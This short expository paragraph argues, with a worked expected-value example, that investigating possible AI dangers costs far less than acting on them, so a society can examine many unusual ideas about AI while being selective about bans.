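Looking into a danger is much cheaper than acting on it. If an investigation costs $1 million, and finding a real danger early would prevent $5 billion of harm, the investigation is worthwhile if the chance of finding one is above 1 in 5,000. Banning a useful technology would need far stronger evidence. A society can therefore afford to investigate many strange ideas about AI, as long as it is much more selective about acting on them.
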